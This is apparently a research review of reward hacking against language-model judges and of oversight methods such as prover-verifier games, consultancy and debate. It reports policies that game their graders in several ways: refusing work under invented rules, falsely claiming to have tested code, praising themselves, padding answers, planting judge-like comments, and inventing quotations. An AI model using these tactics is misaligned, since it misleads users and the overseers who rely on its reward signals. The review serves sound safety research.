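*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small mathematics verifier that did well on a fixed test set. After about 450 training steps, its rewards climbed above those given by GPT-4o, which served as an independent check, and the policy's accuracy eventually collapsed. A fixed test can also become outdated as the policy improves. In one study cited in *Checking the Checkers*, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

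*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar failure in a system that automatically rewrites a model's instructions without changing its parameters. One judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the small sample its developers used to tune it, but on only 52% of the full set. Another judge assessed the model's explanations. The system learned to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of terms that judge scored highly, and the pass rate rose from 23% to 80%.

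One response is to measure a judge's accuracy separately from its usefulness in training, as *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) does. But it grades the trained policies with gpt-oss-120b, the model that Liu and colleagues' policy fooled. An outside grader, even a stronger one, can't expose an exploit that also works on that grader.

### Whether people would believe the invented rules

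Liu and colleagues read the outputs themselves but did not ask other people to rate them, so they did not test whether the strategy also works on people.

Most people would probably reject the refusal about habits. The user asked for an essay and can see that she hasn't received one, and the model's praise for its own refusal would look odd. She might still believe the first sentence, because chatbots do refuse some requests under rules that users usually can't see. The false justification would then have convinced her, even though she would be unhappy with the result.

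The researchers trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time. The new policy scored about 91% on the creative-writing prompts and 86% on a set of difficult coding and mathematics prompts, where the first policy had scored 39%. When a user asked for a short program to take screenshots from a video, the new policy wrote one and said it had tested the program on a Mac, although it could not run code. Many users would believe that claim, at least until they had trouble with the program.

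The policy was less subtle in the rest of the answer, where it made up detailed formatting requirements, presented them as the user's, and met them. GPT-4.1 penalized the competing answer for ignoring these requirements. The user would not have made this mistake because she knew what she had asked for, but a hired rater skimming a long answer might have.

### Fluent mistakes in arithmetic

A judge can reward invented rules, which a person can easily spot, but it can also reward ordinary wrong answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The judges received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. Wang separately checked each policy's most probable answers to 200 new problems.

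| Policy | Source of reward | Correct answers, before → after 150 steps | Answers the judge accepts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B judge | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | 3B judge | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | 7B judge | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B judge | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | 3B judge | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5B | 7B judge | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

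Accuracy never rose by more than four points at any stage in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. To test whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger policy then improved by 5.4 points on a set of 500 problems. The smaller one showed no clear gain, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges, but its accuracy didn't fall to 9% as it had when a judge supplied the reward.

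During training, the policy chooses its words with some randomness, and the answers it produced this way became more accurate. In one run, their accuracy on new problems rose by 23 points in 50 steps, while the accuracy of the policy's most probable answers hardly changed. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently, but a developer who watched only the training answers would have been reassured by the rise in accuracy.

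One of the answers the 7B judge accepted is to a problem about three children who draw pictures. The policy correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. This comes closer to a convincing error than a refusal based on an invented rule does, because every step before the last is correct. A reader who skims the solution could miss the mistake, though checking the sum reveals it.

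Testing judges before training predicted their later errors better in Wang's runs than in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Judges that were better at telling the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones at the start generally accepted fewer wrong answers later (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a wide margin of error). This is probably because the policies exploited ordinary wrong solutions, which were already common in the test. But the test predicted later errors only roughly. A Llama judge and an OLMo judge of similar size each accepted a little over a quarter of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training, but 76% and 89% by the end.

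### Rubrics that reward saying more

For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Three leading models from different companies graded the results.

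Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The most common mistake was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer satisfied only one part.

The strong judge applied the rubric fairly well, but the rubric was incomplete. The outside judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they judged the answers as a whole. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

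About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on being correct or leaving things out. Listing facts that belong in a medical answer is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. After training, answers were longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, much like the most fact-heavy conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

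Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask people to judge the trained answers. The outside judges agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but they may share weaknesses with the judges used in training. The team also ran training only once per setting. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training, so it had learned something useful as well.

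*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows the same incentive in a task where researchers can compute exactly which reasons support a decision. The model had to apply rules about who may access what, and cite its reasons. One grader was a program that checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient. The model learned to pad its list with irrelevant reasons. Its score from this grader ended at 0.94, while a measure of how faithfully it cited the real reasons fell from 0.73 to 0.67 on 96 test cases. A language-model judge that credits relevant points without penalizing irrelevant ones would create the same incentive.

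Self-praise, which Liu and colleagues' policy learned on its own, does enough harm by itself to matter. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer praised itself. A model trained on instructions with this bonus scored 23.7 on a test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without it and 31.7 for the untrained model. But the model trained with the bonus scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 versus 8.5 without it), so a developer relying on that benchmark would have chosen the model that was worse at following instructions.

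The policy took 478 steps to start exploiting the self-praise bonus, but only 116 when the researchers rewarded particular words instead. In the first 60 steps, answers containing self-praise were less likely to be good, so the part of the reward for good answers discouraged it. A short trial run can therefore miss the problem.

### When judge-based training improves the answers

Training with a judge can also make a model more accurate. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. After training, the researchers rescored the models on new questions using the truth, on a scale where 100 means that every answer is right. These are the results for one of their three sets of questions:

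| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.3 | 80.7 |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without reference answers | 72.8 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reference answers | 72.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reference answers, lenient | 65.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reference answers, strict | 66.9 | 69.0 |

The judges that helped either had the reference answer or were much stronger than the policy. The small judge without references accepted most answers at its usual threshold, so the policy never learned to answer "I don't know."

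Making this judge stricter led it to reject some answers about former countries that it rated as probably right. Llama then learned to say "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former capitals that it could previously answer, although the judge had rejected only eleven correct answers of this kind among 750 training questions. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

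Wrong answers carried over to new questions much less than this doubt did. If a judge accepted a false answer, the policy mostly memorized it for that one question. The form of an answer did carry over, and a grader that favoured long answers made the policy write longer ones everywhere. This may explain why invented rules spread so well in Liu and colleagues' experiment, since a policy can use the same template for any request. But Yue and Vance did not test this for justifications, because their models gave short answers without reasons.

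Even with good judges, the models learned few new facts. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with a simple procedure in which the untrained model answers each question 32 times and says it doesn't know where its answers disagree most. On average, training with the answer key or a good judge beat this procedure by at most one point, so the models had mainly learned to recognize what they were unsure of.

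Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, also improved factual accuracy with a judge that compared each answer with a reference. They trained a Qwen3 reasoning model that tended to produce irrelevant associations when asked for a fact. Ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, from 18.9% to 23.6%. With the same kind of judge, a method that started some training answers with the first words of a direct reply raised it to 28.3%. The gain on a second test was smaller, from 16.1% to 18.6%. Most of this improvement seems to come from better use of knowledge already in the model.

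Giving a judge reference answers doesn't always stop a policy from exploiting it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a training run in which a 72-billion-parameter judge had reference answers, but the policy still ended up writing short opening phrases with no solution after them. Successful training requires a judge that uses its reference answers and a policy that can find correct answers often enough to be rewarded for them.

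For tasks without reference answers, there is some evidence that people prefer the trained model's answers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind comparison of answers from before and after training. A majority of annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the original model's in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. The study was small, the annotators were not experts, and it measured preference, which can rise without any gain in correctness, as it did among Wen and colleagues' raters.

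A judge that compares final answers with a reference can reward correct answers without improving the justifications, as in Wen and colleagues' control experiment. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that models trained to reach the right final answer in mathematics still often write invalid proofs and often judge obviously flawed proofs to be valid.

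## Evaluators that are retrained, ask questions or hear the other side

The graders described so far usually marked each answer once, by the same standard throughout training, and without questioning the policy. Developers can instead retrain a grader after a policy has fooled it, let it question the policy before it decides, or show it a second model's argument for the other side. Each change gives the grader a different advantage that a listener in a dispute has, and one may work where another fails.

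### Retraining the grader between rounds

Gao and colleagues only estimated what retraining would achieve, but Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried something similar with school mathematics problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, they call the policy a prover and its grader a verifier. The verifier was usually a much smaller language model, built with about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover.

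In one experiment, the prover earned its reward only by convincing the verifier. The researchers trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then trained a new verifier on data that included these outputs, labelled as correct or incorrect, and started again. In later rounds, the prover generally took more steps to become this inaccurate, and some verifiers eventually withstood all 8,000 steps of an attack. An automated grader's standard can therefore change after a deception, but it changes between rounds of training, whereas a friend's would change after the first lie.

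Their main method gave the prover two roles. A prompt told it to be either "helpful", which meant writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or "sneaky", which meant writing wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The researchers wanted the result to have two properties:

- completeness: the helpful prover always gives a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it;
- soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

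Real models can only come close to this. Soundness requires much more than accuracy on ordinary answers, because it also covers answers that someone has deliberately searched for. Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was accurate on ordinary answers but was not sound.

The reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If *s* is the difference, then

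reward = *s*, if *s* is positive and the solution suits the role

reward = −*s*, if *s* is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role

reward = −1, if *s* is zero or negative

For example, a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average adds 0.5 to the sneaky prover's reward and subtracts 0.5 from the helpful prover's. The researchers also tried a stricter reward that put correctness (or, for the sneaky prover, incorrectness) first, but training went worse. They suspect the two provers quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier learn to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics.

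The sneaky prover's early mistakes were obvious. Asked how many glasses of lemonade a seller has left, it rambled about lemonade being a sweet drink. A later solution concerns two flatmates who split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. Each gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution is clear and orderly, but it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. The original argument predicts convincing errors of this kind, but here the researchers had asked the prover to produce one.

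### Whether the effects carry over to people

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions in 45 seconds each, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. Solutions from a prover rewarded only for correct answers became long and strange, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over successive rounds, and by the end they were as easy to judge as the original model's and far more often correct.

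The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. In a pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit, people judged its solutions less accurately as training progressed. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired or careless, although practice would have made them more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. In the same pilot, the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly on solutions from the experiment that rewarded only persuasion.

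Both legibility and deceptiveness thus seem to transfer from a small verifier to people, though the evidence for legibility is much stronger. This is surprising because the verifier learned from answer keys, so it could not have copied human raters' weaknesses. People and small language models must find some of the same things easy or hard to check.

### Why a committed verifier can be sound

Within each round, the verifier is a fixed grader because it doesn't change while the provers train against it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a fixed verifier need not be exploitable. In their theorem, the verifier chooses its standard first, knowing that the provers will respond as profitably as they can. An outcome is stable if neither side could gain by changing its strategy, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium when one side moves first. The theorem states that if the provers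 could write any solution, the stable outcomes are exactly those with completeness and soundness.

The proof is by contradiction. At a stable outcome, the verifier makes no mistakes about the solutions it actually receives. Suppose it would give some other wrong solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover could then earn more by switching to that solution, so the outcome would not be stable. Similarly, a helpful prover that gave a wrong answer could gain by switching to a correct one, and a verifier that rejected a correct solution could gain by accepting it.

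As with the committed listeners of game theory, then, being fixed is less of a problem for an ordinary grader than not having been searched for loopholes first. But the theorem doesn't show how to find a sound verifier. A verifier that already knew every answer would be sound, but that is little help to a developer who needs a small model to check a large one. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach a stable outcome. In their experiments, it became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Their method also needs correct answers to train both models, so it can't be applied directly to essays or advice.

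### The price of being easy to check

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at about 20 percentage points (60% correct instead of 80%). They propose to avoid it by separating solving from explaining. They train one model, the solver, to find correct answers. A second model, the translator, then rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

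| Model | Correct answers on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover that solves and explains | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the single prover may exaggerate the benefit, because that prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not ask people to judge the translations either, so it is unknown whether people would find them easier to check.

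A translator also has to defend the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was for 43% of problems. Kim and Lee's reward discourages the translator from defending wrong answers too well, but it still favours a mildly convincing argument over an unconvincing one. An argument for a wrong answer gets a reward of −0.5 if it scores half a standard deviation above the average of the translator's attempts, and −2 if it scores below average.

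### Questions that a cheat cannot prepare for

A retrained verifier still decides without asking questions. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied what a verifier can gain by asking them, in work on interactive proofs. The prover may be far more powerful than the verifier, and the verifier has no reason to trust it.

A standard example uses two graphs, each a set of numbered dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if you can turn one into the other by renumbering the dots. A prover can show that they have the same structure by giving the renumbering. Proving that they differ is harder, because the verifier can't try every renumbering. Even 20 dots can be renumbered in more than two quintillion ways.

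The verifier can instead test the prover. It secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, renumbers the dots at random, and asks which graph the result came from. If the graphs differ in structure, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they have the same structure, the result is equally likely to have come from either, so a cheating prover can only guess and is right half the time. The probability that it guesses correctly in 20 rounds out of 20 is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

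The verifier only has to toss coins, shuffle numbers and record what it chose. It does not need the prover's method for comparing graphs. So even a very simple program can question a far more capable prover well enough to expose its false claims.

The test works only if the prover cannot predict the questions. One of the training runs described earlier produced 76,800 answers. In that many attempts, a policy that could only guess would have about a 7% chance of passing 20 fresh rounds even once, and passing once would not help it the next time. If the verifier reused the same 20 coin tosses, the policy could learn from a single success how to pass every later test.

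Ordinary arguments rarely allow questions as good as these. The verifier knows the right answer to each of its own questions, and a mathematical proof guarantees that a cheat can do no better than guess. The friend who has read *Circus* comes fairly close, because she can check a reply against the book, but many listeners have nothing to check replies against. A fluent liar may also have a good answer to every question, so we can't assume that each question halves his chances.

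### Questioning a single adviser

Researchers have tested questioning in a set-up called consultancy. A judge who doesn't know the answer to a question talks with one adviser, who argues for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories that the human advisers could read but the human judges could not. The judges could ask questions for as long as they liked, though this slightly lowered their score. They chose the correct answer 74% of the time, although beforehand they had almost always thought the two answers about equally likely.

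In a later experiment, questioning an adviser did not make people more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people question Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. The participants' accuracy was 51.3% before the conversation and 48.8% afterwards.

One likely reason for the difference is that Michael and colleagues' software highlighted every genuine quotation from the story. A judge who asked for evidence could get quotations she knew were real, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants got only more of the adviser's words. But the experiments differed in other ways too. Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly experienced debaters, and they learned the correct answer after each session, so they could improve with practice.

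Neither experiment compared the same conversations with and without questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal made this comparison in preliminary tests with a model judge and found that its questions had no significant effect on accuracy (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). They report that Khan and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024. So there is little evidence that a judge's questions help much when it can't check the replies.

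### Adding an opponent

In debate, a second expert argues for the other answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They argued that training for debate would encourage honesty as long as it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

An opponent who has read the story knows what the judge ought to ask. If one debater said that Parks wore a false skin, the other could quote the lines in which Parks describes finding no difference between his body and a human one, even if the judge didn't think to ask for them.

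In Michael and colleagues' study, judges who heard human debaters were right 84% of the time, ten percentage points more than in consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do better. However, when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate and consultancy did equally well. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

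Later studies asked whether debate helps mainly by bringing out evidence that the judge can't see. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who could not read the source text, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without such hidden information and found that it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer without a debate.

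### People and models as judges of debates

Carro and colleagues recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The participants read a finished debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers also gave the debates to several language models. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer before and after reading the debate. The models in the table were not told what to believe.

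| Judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | Not tested |

People improved after a debate, but they were still only a little better than guessing. The percentages correspond to about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to show that the final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% really differ. The debate group's large improvement is stronger evidence for debate.

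Combining people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers weighted several people's votes by their confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in groups didn't improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), probably because nobody could prove the answer, as a group member can in the card task.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) supports debate for human judges too. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views. Among those with mainstream views, consultancy also raised confidence in a wrong answer more often than debate did.

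Debate had no such consistent effect on the models. They already answered most questions correctly, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall than people's did. Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both debate and consultancy, though only the drop after consultancy was statistically significant. Discussion among several copies of Sonnet 4 did not reliably lead them to the correct answer either. In groups of three, a lone judge with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the correct one only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the group contained different models.

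*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that when debaters take turns, the second speaker has a significant advantage. It also found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe, which should favor the truth when those beliefs are correct. But when a judge compared arguments in pairs, it rated arguments that went against the debater's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

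### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out why debate helps some model judges and not others. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

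The critic helped in three of five model pairings. The judges' false positive rates were 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, and the judges rejected about as many correct solutions. For training, reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false negatives.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. The judge also checked solutions much less often once it had the critic's opinion, and summarized the criticism instead of testing it. These judges skipped a check they might have been able to make, as did the models to which Pradhan and Goley gave impossible statistics. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

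The first criticism produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, developers could get most of the benefit of debate by asking a second model for one objection. But these models had not been trained against the judge, and further rounds may matter more when both sides are learning to win.

### Training a policy against an opponent

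Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on difficult mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language-model judge supplies the reward. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had no access to the correct answers and did not change during training.

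In the debate version, the policy also played a critic that argued against the policy's solutions. The judge evaluated each exchange eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the policy scored 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic.

Without a critic, the policy learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained them. The policy's reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before, and the policy kept its accuracy.

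| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who hears a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy was small. But a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer than one whose accuracy peaks and then collapses.

The judge's standard was fixed throughout, yet the judge resisted a policy that had fooled it before. The critic learned alongside the solver and could point out the solver's latest tricks, which gave the judge some of the benefit of retraining. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn did no better than no critic.

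But a critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. Some of its prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to object anyway because it was not rewarded for agreeing. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

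Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits a critic will exploit the judge by default. They describe similar work by Wells and colleagues in which the policy's accuracy rose but its critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections.

This experiment comes closest to testing the comparative claim, because it trained similar policies with and without an opponent to contest their justifications. It supports the claim that contesting justifications reduces reward hacking, but the opponent was a machine. No people judged the solutions, and accuracy was based only on final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining errors had become more or less convincing.

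### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also assumes that the honest debater can show the judge where an argument goes wrong. Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 1,000 steps, one of them mistaken, and every step looks equally plausible to both debaters. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false. But if she can ask the judge to examine only one step, her chance of picking the mistaken one is one in a thousand. The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because a sound one may look the same.

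Theorists call these obfuscated arguments. The story debates mostly avoid them, since a short quotation can often settle the question. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded to the problem by proposing prover–estimator debate, in which the opponent estimates how likely the steps are to be true instead of having to refute one. The debate experiments described here didn't test this proposal, so they give little reason to expect debate to work on arguments too complicated for either side to check.

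### Judges that give way in conversation

Letting a judge talk with the policy creates a further risk, because some language models abandon correct answers as soon as somebody disagrees. *Correction or Manipulation?* measured this in seven models, using questions that a model answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user insisted on the correct answer when the model was wrong, and on an incorrect answer when the model was right. The user repeated the answer, claimed to be an expert, or named a textbook without saying what was in it, but never gave a reason.

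Llama 3.3 70B gave up its correct answer in at least 96% of these conversations, compared with 4% when the user only asked it to check its answer. The three Ministral models gave way to a mistaken user in 53% to 81% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of pressure, while two versions of GPT-6 Luna did so in at most 25%. All the models except the two GPT-6 Luna versions accepted at least 79% of valid corrections, mainly because they accepted almost any correction. A developer who tested only whether models accept valid corrections would have wrongly preferred them to GPT-6 Luna.

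When users cited a textbook, five of the seven models became more likely to give in, and four of them became worse at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong. Users who were wrong cited a textbook that did not exist. More forceful wording made little difference to most models. According to earlier work cited in the study, detailed but incorrect reasoning also makes models more likely to give in.

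These models were defending their own answers rather than grading someone else's, so the percentages don't apply directly to judges used in training. But a policy that can reply to its judge could learn to cite a made-up textbook, just as the story policy learned to invent quotations. False citations can also mislead a judge that only reads a finished answer, but then the policy can't keep arguing until the judge accepts it.

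Telling a model to change its answer only for reasons that hold up when it rechecks them can make it reject right corrections as well as wrong ones. With this instruction, Llama abandoned 11% of its correct answers when a self-declared expert disputed them, down from 97%. But when the expert was right, Llama accepted only 38% of the corrections, down from 99%.

In a second experiment, the same models worked as customer-service agents who were allowed to change the email address on an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never made the change without that confirmation, in 960 conversations each, even when the user claimed authority or kept insisting. One of the five was Llama, which had given up nearly every correct answer under pressure but here could rely on a message that the user could not alter.
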